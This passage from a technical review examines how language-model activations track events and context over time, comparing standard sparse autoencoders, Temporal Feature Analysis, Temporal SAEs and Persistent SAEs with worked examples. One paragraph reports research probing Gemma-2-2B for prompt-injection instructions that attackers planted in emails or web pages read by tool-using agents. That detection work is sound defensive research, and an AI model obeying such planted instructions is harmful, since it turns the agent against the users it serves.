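*Meandering on Manifolds*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire co-written by Lubana, follows activations over whole short stories. The researchers studied emotion because it often changes as a story develops, and they looked for it in Llama-3.1-8B in two ways.

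Researchers asked the model to rate the story so far after each sentence, from 0 to 10, for surprise, disgust, anger, happiness, sadness and fear. They also ran the model on the stories without asking about emotions and recorded its activation at the last token of every sentence. They fitted a curved surface, called a manifold, to these activations. As a story's emotional tone changed, the model's activations moved along this surface. In a UMAP projection, the average positions of the six emotions resembled how people arrange them by how pleasant and energetic they are.

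Sampling only the last token helps here because that token is often a full stop, so differences between two points must come largely from the preceding text. The result is good evidence that a model carries information about a story from sentence to sentence without being asked to.

However, changes in emotion need not coincide with event boundaries. Mara's tone hardly changes between washing the bowl and waiting for the bus, although most readers would mark a boundary there. A single kitchen scene could also turn from happy to sad in one sentence. Goodfire did not compare the paths with event boundaries. With one point per sentence, it would also be hard to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one within a sentence.

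### Recognising kinds of text from averaged activations

A different approach is to divide the text first and then test whether each piece has a recognisable activation. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) did this with chunks that mostly correspond to paragraphs. They ran each chunk through Mistral-7B, averaged its activations at each layer, and trained simple classifiers to predict the genre from the average.

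The study used two datasets. For the first, a version of Mistral generated texts from 669 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo divided these texts into chunks and labelled them as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code. People then checked the labels and removed the wrong ones. The second was CORE, an existing collection of web texts in which each whole text has one label, such as news report, opinion or personal blog.

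The best classifiers reached a macro F1 score of 0.98 on the generated texts and 0.71 on CORE. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 weights every genre equally. Scores were generally higher in deeper layers.

The gap between the datasets probably has several causes. CORE has eight categories instead of five, and some of them, such as opinion pieces and personal blogs, are harder to tell apart than code and speeches. The checking may also have removed ambiguous chunks from the generated set. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues held back 20% of the data for testing, but if chunks from the same generated text ended up in both the training and test sets, a classifier could have scored higher by recognising the text.

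They repeated the procedure on a copy of Mistral with random parameters to find out how much of the score came from training. This copy hasn't learned anything about language, but it still gives different tokens different vectors. The average over a chunk therefore roughly records which tokens the chunk contains, and a classifier can learn that curly brackets suggest code and quotation marks suggest speech.

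The classifiers did better on the trained model than on the random one, which shows that training makes genre easier to read from the activations. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also take this as evidence that the classifiers do not rely on spurious correlations, but that conclusion is too strong. Classifiers on the random model still scored above chance, so token counts alone reveal something about genre, and the classifiers on the trained model can use them too. The comparison also does not show where one chunk ends and another begins, because the researchers supplied those divisions and then took averages that discard the order of the tokens.

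### Gradual drift can look like a boundary

Activations depend on context, change with position, and carry information about a story's tone and genre. All of this could be true if activations simply drifted as the text went on.

Suppose an activation is a two-dimensional vector that turns by 3° with every token. Call the first 20 tokens one event and the next 20 another. Pairs of tokens within an event have an average cosine similarity of about 0.91, while pairs from different events average about 0.46. The activations appear to separate the events clearly, even though the vector turns by the same 3° between tokens 20 and 21 as between any other neighboring tokens. The difference in similarity arises because tokens in the same event are usually closer together.

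An activation that drifts steadily through 60° over 20 tokens covers the same angle as one that stays still for 20 tokens and then turns 60° at once, but only the second has a real boundary. Comparing only pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart, such as five places, distinguishes the two cases. If the change is sudden, pairs that straddle the boundary are less similar than pairs entirely on one side of it, whereas under steady drift an event boundary between two tokens doesn't affect their similarity.

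## Methods that separate slow context from new information

A model's activation at the word "bus" in Mara's story may contain information about both the word and the scene, such as where Mara is and what she is doing there. Raw activations mix the two, so a similarity map can reflect either. Several groups have tried to split activations into a part that lasts for many tokens and a part that changes with each token. Standard SAEs don't make this split, and Lubana and colleagues argue that the SAE training objective works against it.

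### What a standard SAE assumes about time

An SAE rewrites the activation x_t of token t as Dz_t, where z_t is called the token's code. Over a text of T tokens, its training loss adds up to

Σ_t [‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λR(z_t)]

Every term in this sum involves a single token. Lubana and colleagues interpret minimising it as a search for the most probable codes given the activations. The squared error then acts as a negative log likelihood. The penalty acts as a negative log prior, which expresses how plausible the codes are before anyone looks at the activations. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the prior is

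P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λR(z_t))

The prior is a product with one identical factor per token, so the codes are independent over time and all follow the same distribution (Proposition 4.1). If a "kitchen" direction has been active for the last ten tokens of Mara's story, under this prior it is no more likely to be active at the next token than at any other token.

The same holds for the number of active directions. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries of every code, so each token gets K directions. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest entries across a batch of tokens, so individual tokens can use more or fewer than K, but the prior doesn't make larger numbers more likely later in a text. Lubana and colleagues contrast this with their finding that the estimated dimension of activations rises with position.

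An SAE trained with an independence prior can still produce codes that are correlated across tokens, because the activations are correlated. If the kitchen direction helps reconstruct every token in the scene, the SAE can use it at every token. The loss just doesn't reward this beyond the improvement in reconstruction.

Proposition 4.2 describes a case in which an SAE does lose structure. Suppose the activations near x lie on a smooth surface with m(x) dimensions, and the SAE can use at most K directions per token. If K < m(x) and the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, it must use different sets of directions for some pair of nearby points.

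The proof is by contradiction. If the SAE used the same K directions throughout the neighbourhood, its outputs there would be weighted sums of those directions and would fill at most K dimensions. The activations fill m(x) > K dimensions, so the SAE would miss some of their variation and its error would be high.

Suppose activations can lie anywhere on a plane (m = 2), and an SAE has a dictionary of 36 directions, one every 10°, and uses one direction per token (K = 1). It represents an activation at 44° with the direction at 40°, and an activation at 46° with the direction at 50°. Both reconstructions are good, since even the largest possible gap, 5°, loses less than 1% of the squared length. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their codes have a similarity of 0 because they share no active direction. If two words from Mara's kitchen had activations like these, a map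 of the raw activations would place them in the same scene, but a map of the SAE codes would not.

The main text of *Priors in Time* states the condition as K ≤ m(x), but the proof only works if K < m(x). When K = m(x), K directions can cover a flat patch completely, and no switch has to occur.

It is also unclear whether the condition holds in real models. Lubana and colleagues measured the effective number of directions across many texts, while m(x) is the number of dimensions close to one activation. The two can differ, as in a circle, which is one-dimensional near each of its points but spans two directions as a whole. The rising estimate therefore doesn't show that K is too small near any particular token, and the proposition remains a possible explanation for what SAEs miss.

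### How long ordinary features last

A feature is one dictionary direction and its entry in the code. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the trace of a standard SAE feature stays in the activations. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They also trained Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small dictionary sits inside a larger one and has to reconstruct activations by itself.

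Their measure starts from tokens where feature j is active and looks τ tokens further on. Let p_j be the length of an activation's projection onto the feature's direction. Then

R_j(τ) = (mean p_j τ tokens later − overall mean p_j) / (mean p_j when active − overall mean p_j)

A persistence of 1 means that the increase fully remains, and 0 means that the projection has returned to its usual level. In natural documents, the median persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens. In a control text made of sentences from different documents, it dropped to about zero much earlier. Fitted curves fell with distance τ roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural documents and τ^−0.9 in the control, so a tenfold increase in distance left about 48% and 13% of the persistence, respectively.

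Lasting information is therefore present along the directions that standard SAEs find, even if the SAE does not use those directions at later tokens. Some of this information may come from related vocabulary. In an article about cosmology, "galaxy" and "telescope" could each push activations along the same direction, even if no information carried over from the earlier word.

Luo and colleagues then tried to improve an SAE's reconstruction by adding a weighted copy of an earlier token's code, with one learned weight per feature. The previous token's code removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's error on Pythia and about 0.40% on Gemma. Codes from unrelated documents did not reduce the error. Earlier context helps very little, at least when each feature is adjusted using only its own earlier value. Two methods could therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well but represent an event very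 differently.

### How Temporal Feature Analysis works

Temporal Feature Analysis keeps the independence prior for one part of the code and drops it for the other. It models each activation as

x_t = D(z_p + z_n)

where z_p is the predictive code, z_n is the novel code, and both use the same dictionary D. For each token, the method works as follows:

1. It multiplies the current activation and all earlier ones by Dᵀ and sets negative entries to zero, which gives every token a dense preliminary code.
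2. An attention layer compares the current token's preliminary code, the query, with those of earlier tokens, the keys. It gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. The weighted average of the earlier codes becomes z_p. According to Luo and colleagues, who retrained the method, it also rescales z_p so that Dz_p comes as close as possible to x_t.
4. It subtracts Dz_p from the activation and encodes what is left with an ordinary SAE: z_n = σ(Dᵀ(x_t − Dz_p)). Here σ is the TopK or BatchTopK rule, which keeps only the largest entries.

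Training then minimises

(1/T) Σ_t [‖x_t − D(z_p + z_n)‖² + λR(z_n)]

The sparsity penalty covers only the novel code, so the predictive code can use many directions at once and stay similar from token to token. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the method still assumes the novel code is independent from one token to the next. The new information at one token may well be related to the new information at the next.

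A small example shows the arithmetic. Let activations have three numbers and let D be the identity matrix, so that multiplying by it changes nothing. Two earlier tokens have the codes (4, 0, 0) and (4, 2, 0), and each gets a weight of 0.5. Then

z_p = 0.5 × (4, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (4, 2, 0) = (4, 1, 0)

If the current activation is (4, 1, 3), the remainder is (0, 0, 3), which is also the novel code. Rescaling has no effect here because (4, 1, 0) is already the multiple closest to the activation. If the first number stood for Mara's kitchen and the third for the bowl, the kitchen would go into the predictive code and the newly mentioned bowl into the novel code.

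The word "predictive" is misleading because the current token supplies the query, so the method already has x_t when it chooses the weights. The predictive code z_p is closer to a projection than a forecast, since it shows how much of the current activation earlier tokens can explain.

Suppose the same two tokens, with the same weights, come before an activation of (8, 2, 3). Rescaling doubles the predictive code from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0), but a forecast made before the current token arrived would have been the same in both cases.

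The difference matters when a word recurs. In the sentence where Mara has the warm loaf under her arm at the bus stop, the attention layer at "loaf" can give most of its weight to the earlier "loaf" in the kitchen. The predictive code would then contain information about the word itself, even if the preceding words had made "loaf" very unlikely. The predictive code can therefore connect tokens because a word is repeated, as well as because they share a situation. For the same reason, the size of the novel code does not measure prediction error in the sense of event segmentation theory.

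### What the trained method learns

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on the activations of 1 billion tokens from the Pile, and trained three kinds of SAE on the same amount of data. *Priors in Time* is inconsistent about which layer of Gemma-2-2B they used. The layer is 15 in the description of the main experiments, but 12 in the training appendix, the discussion and the link to the public demonstration. Layer 12 is almost certainly right, because they say in the discussion that they chose layers about halfway through each model, and they list 12 for Gemma and 15 for Llama-3.1-8B.

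The table shows the normalised reconstruction error on Gemma, where 0 means perfect reconstruction. "Predictive only" is a separately trained version without a novel code.

| Method | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.152 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.149 |
| TopK SAE | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.154 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Predictive only | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

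Temporal Feature Analysis has the lowest error on stories, ties with the BatchTopK SAE on web text and is slightly worse than it on code. In these tests, adding the predictive code reduced accuracy slightly at most, but did not improve it across all three kinds of text.

Luo and colleagues got worse results when they retrained the method with a dictionary of 16,384 directions. On Gemma, it explained 62% of the variance in activations, against 73% for a BatchTopK SAE. On Pythia, the figures were 91% and 94%. The method competes with their own, and they trained it on about 0.5 billion tokens, half as many as Lubana and colleagues used. That may be too few, since the method's attention layer alone has about 1.07 billion parameters, while their standard SAE for Gemma has 75.5 million. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the method can match an SAE but needs more training to do so.

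The predictive code is also hard to interpret one feature at a time. In the retrained Gemma version, the combined code had an average of almost 3,700 active directions per token, and the 20 that contributed most explained only 29% of the variance. The novel code is sparse, so researchers can try to name its features as they do with an SAE. Lubana and colleagues showed examples that seemed easy to name, such as features for optimism and slang. Luo and colleagues scored the novel features by having a language model describe each one and use the description to predict where the feature is active. On Gemma, these features scored 0.78, compared with 0.87 for BatchTopK features.

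Predictive codes have many active entries but vary in few independent ways. In Gemma, about 2,000 dictionary directions were used mainly in the predictive code and about 8,000 mainly in the novel code. Within a text, the predictive codes had an effective dimension of 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel codes. The low dimension is consistent with a code that describes a few slowly changing situations, but averaging over earlier tokens could also reduce variation.

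Lubana and colleagues also found that the predictive part made up 76% of the reconstruction's norm (its length as a vector) on stories, 81% on web text and 74% on code. They relate this to their earlier finding that context explains up to 80% of the variance in activations, but norm and variance are different quantities. On stories, the predictive part explained only 11% of the variance when used alone, while the novel part explained 64%.

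A part of an activation can have a large norm and still explain little variance if it barely changes. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) share the component (10, 0), which makes up most of each vector's length but none of the difference between them. Similarly, a large predictive part could consist mostly of something that stays constant throughout a text. Event structure would have to appear in how the predictive part changes from one scene to the next, which its norm doesn't measure.

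The two parts were also nearly perpendicular, and Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the parts capture separate information. But if the method rescales the predictive code as Luo and colleagues describe, this is largely automatic, because subtracting the closest multiple of a vector always leaves a remainder perpendicular to it.

### Competition between the two parts

The loss depends only on how well the sum of the two parts matches the activation and on the sparsity penalty, so different ways of dividing the activation can achieve similar losses.

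Lubana and colleagues found that the novel code accounted for most of the reconstruction early in training, because reconstructing an activation from itself is easier than reconstructing it from earlier ones. As the dictionary improved, the predictive code started to contribute and training became erratic. In successful runs, the predictive code then took over most of the reconstruction.

In some runs, the novel part later took over again suddenly, leaving the predictive code useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama, where switching from TopK to BatchTopK solved the problem. The paper suggests that a better loss would train the predictive part to match the activation by itself and the novel part to match only the remainder.

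The method also behaved differently late in the model. At layer 26 of Llama, about four fifths of the way through, the novel part explained most of the signal. Lubana and colleagues think that late layers may discard context that the model doesn't need for the next token. This is plausible, but the result looks much like an unsuccessful training run at an earlier layer, so it is hard to tell whether the layer or the training is responsible. They also report that the predictive code follows events in stories and speaker roles in chats. These positive results could also depend on the training run, so it would be useful to know whether independently trained versions agree.

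### Rewarding agreement between neighbours

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, encourage slow features without giving the encoder access to earlier tokens. Lubana and colleagues sometimes call their own method "Temporal SAE" too, but Bhalla and colleagues' version has no attention layer and produces a single sparse code from the current activation. It uses pairs of tokens only during training.

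They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, which should capture meaning and context, and leave 80% for low-level features such as grammar. Let D_H and z_H be the high-level parts of the dictionary and the code. Leaving out constant offsets, the loss for a token is

‖x_t − D_H z_H‖² + ‖x_t − Dz‖²

The high-level features thus have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level features fill in what is missing. A Matryoshka SAE has the same two terms. Bhalla and colleagues add a contrastive term, which compares each token's high-level code with the code of the token just before it and with codes from other texts. For a batch of N neighbouring pairs, it is

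−(1/N) Σ_i log [exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σ_j exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ʲ⁾)]

Here z is the high-level code, s is cosine similarity, and i and j index the pairs. A second term does the same in the other direction, starting from the earlier token.

Suppose there are two pairs, and a token's code has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other pair's earlier token. The token then contributes about 0.37 to the loss. If both similarities were 0.9, it would contribute 0.69. To lower the loss, codes therefore have to resemble their neighbours more than they resemble codes from other texts, so making all the codes the same doesn't help.

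The Temporal SAE reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations about as well as other SAEs did. It explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than a BatchTopK SAE. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by each feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores mean smoother features. On Gemma, the high-level features scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding part of the Matryoshka SAE. The whole dictionary scored about the same as the other SAEs because its low-level features were less smooth.

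Luo and colleagues reproduced the difference between high-level and low-level features on Gemma but not on Pythia, where the high-level features of their retrained Temporal SAE were less smooth (0.18) than the low-level ones (0.11). The contrastive term evidently does not guarantee slow features in every model or training run.

To test what Temporal SAE features encode, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on tokens from multiple-choice exam questions. The probes had to identify each token's part of speech, the question it came from, and that question's subject. Probes on Temporal SAE features did better than probes on the other SAEs for subject and question, and about as well for part of speech. The question label is the closest to an event label, since it identifies a continuous stretch of text. But a question also has its own vocabulary, which could help a probe recognise it.

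On Pythia, replacing the contrastive term with a simple penalty on the difference between neighbouring codes lowered the probe score by 0.10 for the question and 0.07 for the subject. Pairing each token instead with a random earlier one, fewer than 25 tokens back, raised the question score by 0.11 and lowered the part-of-speech score by 0.10. The timescale of the comparison therefore affects what the features represent.

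Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm*. The eight most active features changed clearly at the boundaries between texts, although some stayed active into the next text. These boundaries are much easier to detect than the one between Mara's kitchen and the bus stop, because the subject, style and vocabulary all change at once.

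Temporal SAEs have an advantage over Temporal Feature Analysis as evidence about a model because their encoder uses only the current activation. If a feature stays active throughout a scene, the information must be available in each token's activation, rather than added by the encoder averaging over earlier tokens. But the training objective is not designed for events, and it pushes the codes of neighbouring tokens together even when an event boundary separates them. The theory behind it also assumes that high-level information stays nearly constant throughout a text, which is more plausible for the topic of an article than for the changing scenes of a story.

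Steering experiments suggest that the high-level features can influence a model's output. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened 30 features one at a time and had a larger model judge whether the resulting text expressed the feature and remained coherent. High-level Temporal SAE features balanced expression of the feature with coherence better than features from other SAEs, which tended to make the model repeat particular words at high strengths. The experiments evaluated the content of generated text, so they do not show that a model uses these features to keep track of events.

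### Learning how long each feature should last

Temporal SAEs require researchers to decide in advance how many features should be slow. Luo and colleagues developed the Persistent SAE to avoid this choice. It computes a sparse code a_t from each activation, as an ordinary SAE does, and then updates a running state for every feature j:

h_{j,t} = λ_j h_{j,t−1} + (1 − λ_j) a_{j,t}

The SAE reconstructs the activation from the states h. Training fits a persistence coefficient λ_j, between 0 and 0.999, for each feature to improve reconstruction. The equation has the same form as the running average behind Staub and colleagues' drift signal, except that each feature has its own rate.

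If λ_j is 0.9 and a feature fires once with strength 1, its state becomes 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081, halving every six to seven tokens. If λ_j is 0.1, the state starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.09 one token later.

Most learned coefficients are small. In Pythia-160M the median was 0.125, and 95% of the coefficients were below 0.445, so nearly all features lost more than half their state within one token. Larger models tended to have higher coefficients, but even at the median of 0.338 in Pythia-12B, a feature lost about two-thirds of its state with each token. Luo and colleagues list as examples five of the slowest features in Gemma-2-2B, which have coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92. Their states halve in roughly three to eight tokens, which is about the length of a phrase or short clause and usually much shorter than an event or a turn.

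The slow features still follow the subject of a text. Luo and colleagues joined passages on different exam subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject from a limited number of features. Choosing the features with the highest coefficients worked almost as well as choosing them using the subject labels. The slow features also tend to fire at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast features tend to fire at nouns. Punctuation and conjunctions often mark where clauses join or end, which fits He and colleagues' finding that activations change in distinctive ways around the end of a sentence.

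In one test, Luo and colleagues joined four sentences about biology, physics, business ethics and politics, and computed a similarity map from the slowest 1% of Gemma's features. The average similarity was 0.57 higher within sentences than between them, compared with a gap of 0.14 for a Temporal SAE's high-level features. Without the running average, the slow features' sparse codes gave a gap of only 0.03, so nearly all of the structure in the slow-feature map comes from the averaging. The averaging may bring out a weak signal about the topic, but it would also make nearby tokens look alike in a text without boundaries.

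Luo and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect hidden instructions over longer distances. They used transcripts of AI agents that carry out banking, travel and office tasks with tools. In some transcripts, an attacker had placed instructions in text that the agent read, such as an email or a web page. The researchers ran the transcripts through Gemma-2-2B and trained a linear probe at the end of the untrusted text to detect such instructions. They then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. They included only failed attacks to keep the probe from relying on the agent's harmful actions.

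Fast features and standard SAE features were the most accurate at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy later fell towards chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal. Luo and colleagues also asked Gemma whether an attack had occurred and shifted its activation along a direction built from the slow features. This shift changed Gemma's answer more consistently than shifts along directions from standard SAEs. The result shows an effect on Gemma's judgement of the transcript, not on the agent that produced it.

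The running state alone can hardly explain a signal that lasts this long. The highest coefficient among the listed Gemma features is 0.918, which leaves less than 2% of the state after 50 tokens. Unless the probe relied on a few features with coefficients close to the limit of 0.999, the slow features must have kept firing after the untrusted text ended, which could happen only if Gemma's own activations still carried information related to the attack.

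## Evidence for event structure in stories

Temporal Feature Analysis splits an activation into a predictive code, which earlier tokens can explain, and a novel code, which the current token adds. The predictive code is therefore a natural place to look for events. Lubana and colleagues examined it in two sets of stories, one from an existing collection and one with labelled event boundaries. They compared it with the novel code and the codes of three standard SAEs, mainly on the base model Gemma-2-2B.

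### Clusters of tokens in simple stories

The first set came from TinyStories, a collection of short stories that language models wrote in simple English. Lubana and colleagues chose stories of up to 100 tokens. In one, a baby goes to a shop to pick something special, finds an old case full of jewels, wraps it with a red bow and looks forward to showing it to his parents.

Lubana and colleagues projected the codes for this story into three dimensions with UMAP, joined the points in reading order, and computed the path's tortuosity, which measures how much it winds. In the conference version, they report scores of 2.8 for the predictive code, 98.2 for the novel code, 86.9 for the TopK SAE and 108.6 for the ReLU SAE. (They give 1,069 for the BatchTopK SAE, possibly a misprint for 106.9.) The raw activations scored 76.9, so the smooth path is a property of the predictive part, not of the activations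 as a whole.

The word "and" occurs seven times in this story. In the SAE plots, tokens mostly lay close to other occurrences of the same word, wherever they came in the text, whereas in the plot of the predictive code they lay close to their neighbours in the story.

Hierarchical clustering gave a similar result. The algorithm starts with each token in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, without information about word order. Lubana and colleagues coloured groups as one cluster if they merged at a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) below 0.2. The clusters from the predictive codes were runs of neighbouring tokens that seemed to match events in the story, while those from the SAE codes contained related words from different places in the text.

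Lubana and colleagues judged this match by eye, and such clusters can form without any event boundaries. For example, if a vector turns by 3° with every token, and all tokens in a cluster must be within a distance of 0.2 (about 37°) of one another, the algorithm has to cut the text into runs of at most 13 tokens. A person looking for events can probably find a reason for many of these cuts.

The smooth path could also come from averaging, because the predictive code is a weighted average over earlier tokens. Suppose every earlier token had the same weight and the tokens' codes were independent with mean zero. The averages over the first m and the first n tokens (m < n) would then have an expected similarity of about √(m/n), which is 0.99 for 50 and 51 tokens and 0.71 for 25 and 50. The path would therefore be smooth even though the text had no structure.

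However, the trained attention layer weights some tokens more than others. Lubana and colleagues plotted its weights for single texts and found blocks, which they relate to parts of events. The blocks are more informative than the smooth path because a simple preference for recent tokens would produce a band along the diagonal instead. But the researchers also found smooth paths and contiguous clusters in computer code, so those two patterns are not specific to stories. Results for Llama-3.1-8B looked similar, although they had not finished training the SAEs for that comparison.

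### Slow and fast parts of the activations

To quantify these impressions, Lubana and colleagues compared the codes with the slow and fast changes in the activations. Each number in an activation varies over the course of the text, and a Fourier transform expresses this variation as a sum of waves. They split the waves into a slow part and a fast part, each with about half of the total energy (the sum of the squared wave sizes).

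Waves counted as slow if they completed at most one cycle every 20 tokens, a tenth of the highest frequency the data can show (one cycle every two tokens). In a 100-token story, the slow part consists of a constant and at most five waves.

They then made a similarity map from each part and from each code, and compared the maps using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA subtracts the row and column averages from each map, then treats each map as one long vector and computes the cosine similarity between the two. The result is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

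| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The two parts of Temporal Feature Analysis closely match the slow and fast changes. SAE codes reflect both, but resemble the fast changes more. Lubana and colleagues conclude that SAEs miss the longer connections needed to follow a story. However, SAE codes seem to retain some slow information, given similarities of 0.35 to 0.37.

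These numbers show that the method works as designed, since averaging over earlier tokens removes fast changes from almost any signal. They are weaker evidence about events, because a close match with the slow part is compatible with both sharp event boundaries and steady drift. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 throughout a 50-token event and −1 throughout the next. It changes abruptly at the boundary, yet about 93% of its energy falls in the slow part. A number that rose and fell gradually over the same 100 tokens would have all its energy there.

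### Similarity within and across events

For the second experiment, Lubana and colleagues wrote three example stories with sudden changes and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, write 50 more like them, most of them shorter than 150 tokens. GPT-5 also labelled the events. For each code, the researchers subtracted the mean vector and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. They averaged the similarities separately for pairs from the same event ("within") and pairs from different events ("across").

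The values below come from a figure in Lubana and colleagues' conference version.

| Code | Within | Across | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive code | 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Novel code | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| TopK SAE | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The figure lists 0.56 and −0.04 under the heading for the novel code, but according to the caption and the main text, it is the predictive code that has high similarity within events. The headings are almost certainly swapped, because the similarity maps show large blocks for the predictive code and only scattered local similarities for the novel code.

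All the SAEs have a small positive gap, so their codes are somewhat related to the events, but the gap for the predictive code is more than four times as large as for any other. In the maps, smaller blocks also lie inside larger ones, which Lubana and colleagues interpret as parts of events within events.

The figure gives no values for the raw activations, which would be a useful comparison. If the gap in the raw activations were already close to 0.60, the method would add little. If it were close to 0.10, the method would either have uncovered structure that other variation hides or have created that structure by averaging. Similarly averaging the raw activations over the last 20 or so tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

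Subtracting the mean can also exaggerate a gap. In an extreme example, six tokens have single-number codes that rise steadily from 1 to 6. Subtracting their mean of 3.5 leaves −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The cosine similarity is now 1 between any two tokens in the same half of the sequence and −1 between any two in different halves, as if there were a sharp boundary in the middle.

The effect is much weaker in codes that vary in many directions, but the predictive codes within a text vary in relatively few directions. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the mean was computed separately for each story or across all 50. Computing the mean from other texts would avoid the problem.

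### The effect of distance between tokens

Gradual drift could also produce a gap, since tokens in the same event are usually closer together. Suppose that the similarity of two tokens depends only on how many places apart they are:

similarity = 1 − 0.15 × distance

Suppose six tokens form two events, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Each event contains two pairs at distance 1 and one pair at distance 2, with similarities of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.70, so the average similarity within each event is 0.80. The nine pairs that cross the boundary have an average distance of 3, so their average similarity is 0.55. The measure shows a gap of 0.25, although nothing changes between tokens 3 and 4.

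Comparing pairs at equal distance removes the gap:

| Distance | Pairs within an event | Pairs across the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 to 5 | none | 0.55 to 0.25 |

In the original measure, pairs at distances 3 to 5 lower the across-event average, but there are no within-event pairs at those distances to compare them with. The measure also barely changes when the boundary moves. If the events were {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, the within-event and across-event averages would be about 0.76 and 0.55, and the gap would still be 0.21.

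If a real event boundary lowered every similarity across it by a further 0.30, neighbouring tokens would have a similarity of 0.85 within an event and 0.55 across the boundary. Tokens two positions apart would show the same 0.30 gap.

Lubana and colleagues do not describe a comparison at equal distance for their stories, so it is unclear how much of the 0.60 gap comes from distance. Their autocorrelation analysis uses a surrogate that replaces every similarity with the average at that distance. Computing the within and across averages for such a surrogate of a story's similarity map would show how large a gap distance alone produces.

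In the six-token example without a boundary, the original and this surrogate both have a gap of 0.25, so the surrogate accounts for the whole gap. In the version with a real boundary, the original gap is 0.55 and the surrogate's is 0.40. The difference of 0.15 is evidence of the boundary, but it understates the size of the change because the surrogate's averages include pairs that span the boundary.

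Later work controls for distance in other ways but doesn't settle the question for stories. Luo and colleagues measured persistence at fixed distances but did not use event boundaries. They also compared similarity within and between sentences, but did not match the pairs by distance.

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) separates the time since one kind of change from the time since another. It uses constructed documents in which, for example, the language switches every six steps and the topic every seven. Because 6 and 7 have no common factor greater than 1, every combination of the two counts occurs once every 42 steps, so the time since the language changed is almost no help in guessing the time since the topic changed. These regular switches are very unlike events in a story, but a similar design could vary the distance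 to the last event boundary independently of a token's position.

Closeness may also contribute to a related result within single sentences. Lubana and colleagues used GPT-5 to create 50 garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes over the subject phrase, the verb and the object phrase. In both kinds of sentence, the verb's predictive code was more similar to the object's (0.85 and 0.79) than to the subject's (0.47 and 0.44). With the BatchTopK SAE, the similarity between verb and subject was 0.05 in one kind of sentence and 0.44 in the other. They interpret the predictive code's stability as a sign that it keeps the possible readings open until the object resolves them. But the values would also be stable if the code did not respond to the ambiguity and mostly reflected how much earlier text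 the phrases share.

### Stories made to have clear boundaries

Events are unusually easy to find in the 50 stories. In one of the three examples that GPT-5 had to imitate, a girl called Alice looks at the night sky with her friend Maya and wishes she could count the stars. Maya then opens her laptop and types a short Python program that calculates an average number of stars per night. The story includes the program, so the text changes from prose to code at that event boundary, and the words, punctuation and line breaks change with it.

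The predictive code might therefore track the type of text instead of the situation. A sharp change between Mara's kitchen and the bus stop, where the format stays the same, would be much stronger evidence that the code tracks events.

GPT-5 both wrote the stories and labeled where their events begin. Lubana and colleagues checked that these boundaries matched their own intuition, but nobody else marked the stories. GPT-5 may well have put the boundaries where most people would, especially since the prompt asked for sudden changes, but its labels can't show how people would treat doubtful cases. Because one model wrote all fifty stories, they may also share habits of wording and pacing, which would make them less independent as evidence than fifty stories by different writers.

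A stronger test would use stories that people have already divided into events, and compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart around the sentence endings. If similarity fell more at endings that many listeners marked as boundaries than at endings that few marked, the codes would also reflect how strong a boundary is, which yes-or-no labels from one model cannot show.

### Probes for character, time, space and causality

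Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, looked for features of a situation instead of its boundaries. They trained a linear probe on BERT's embeddings to recognise words that refer to characters, time, space and causality. Changes in such features help people decide where events begin. BERT is an older Google model that uses text on both sides of a word, so its vector for the word can depend on later text, unlike an activation in the models discussed so far.

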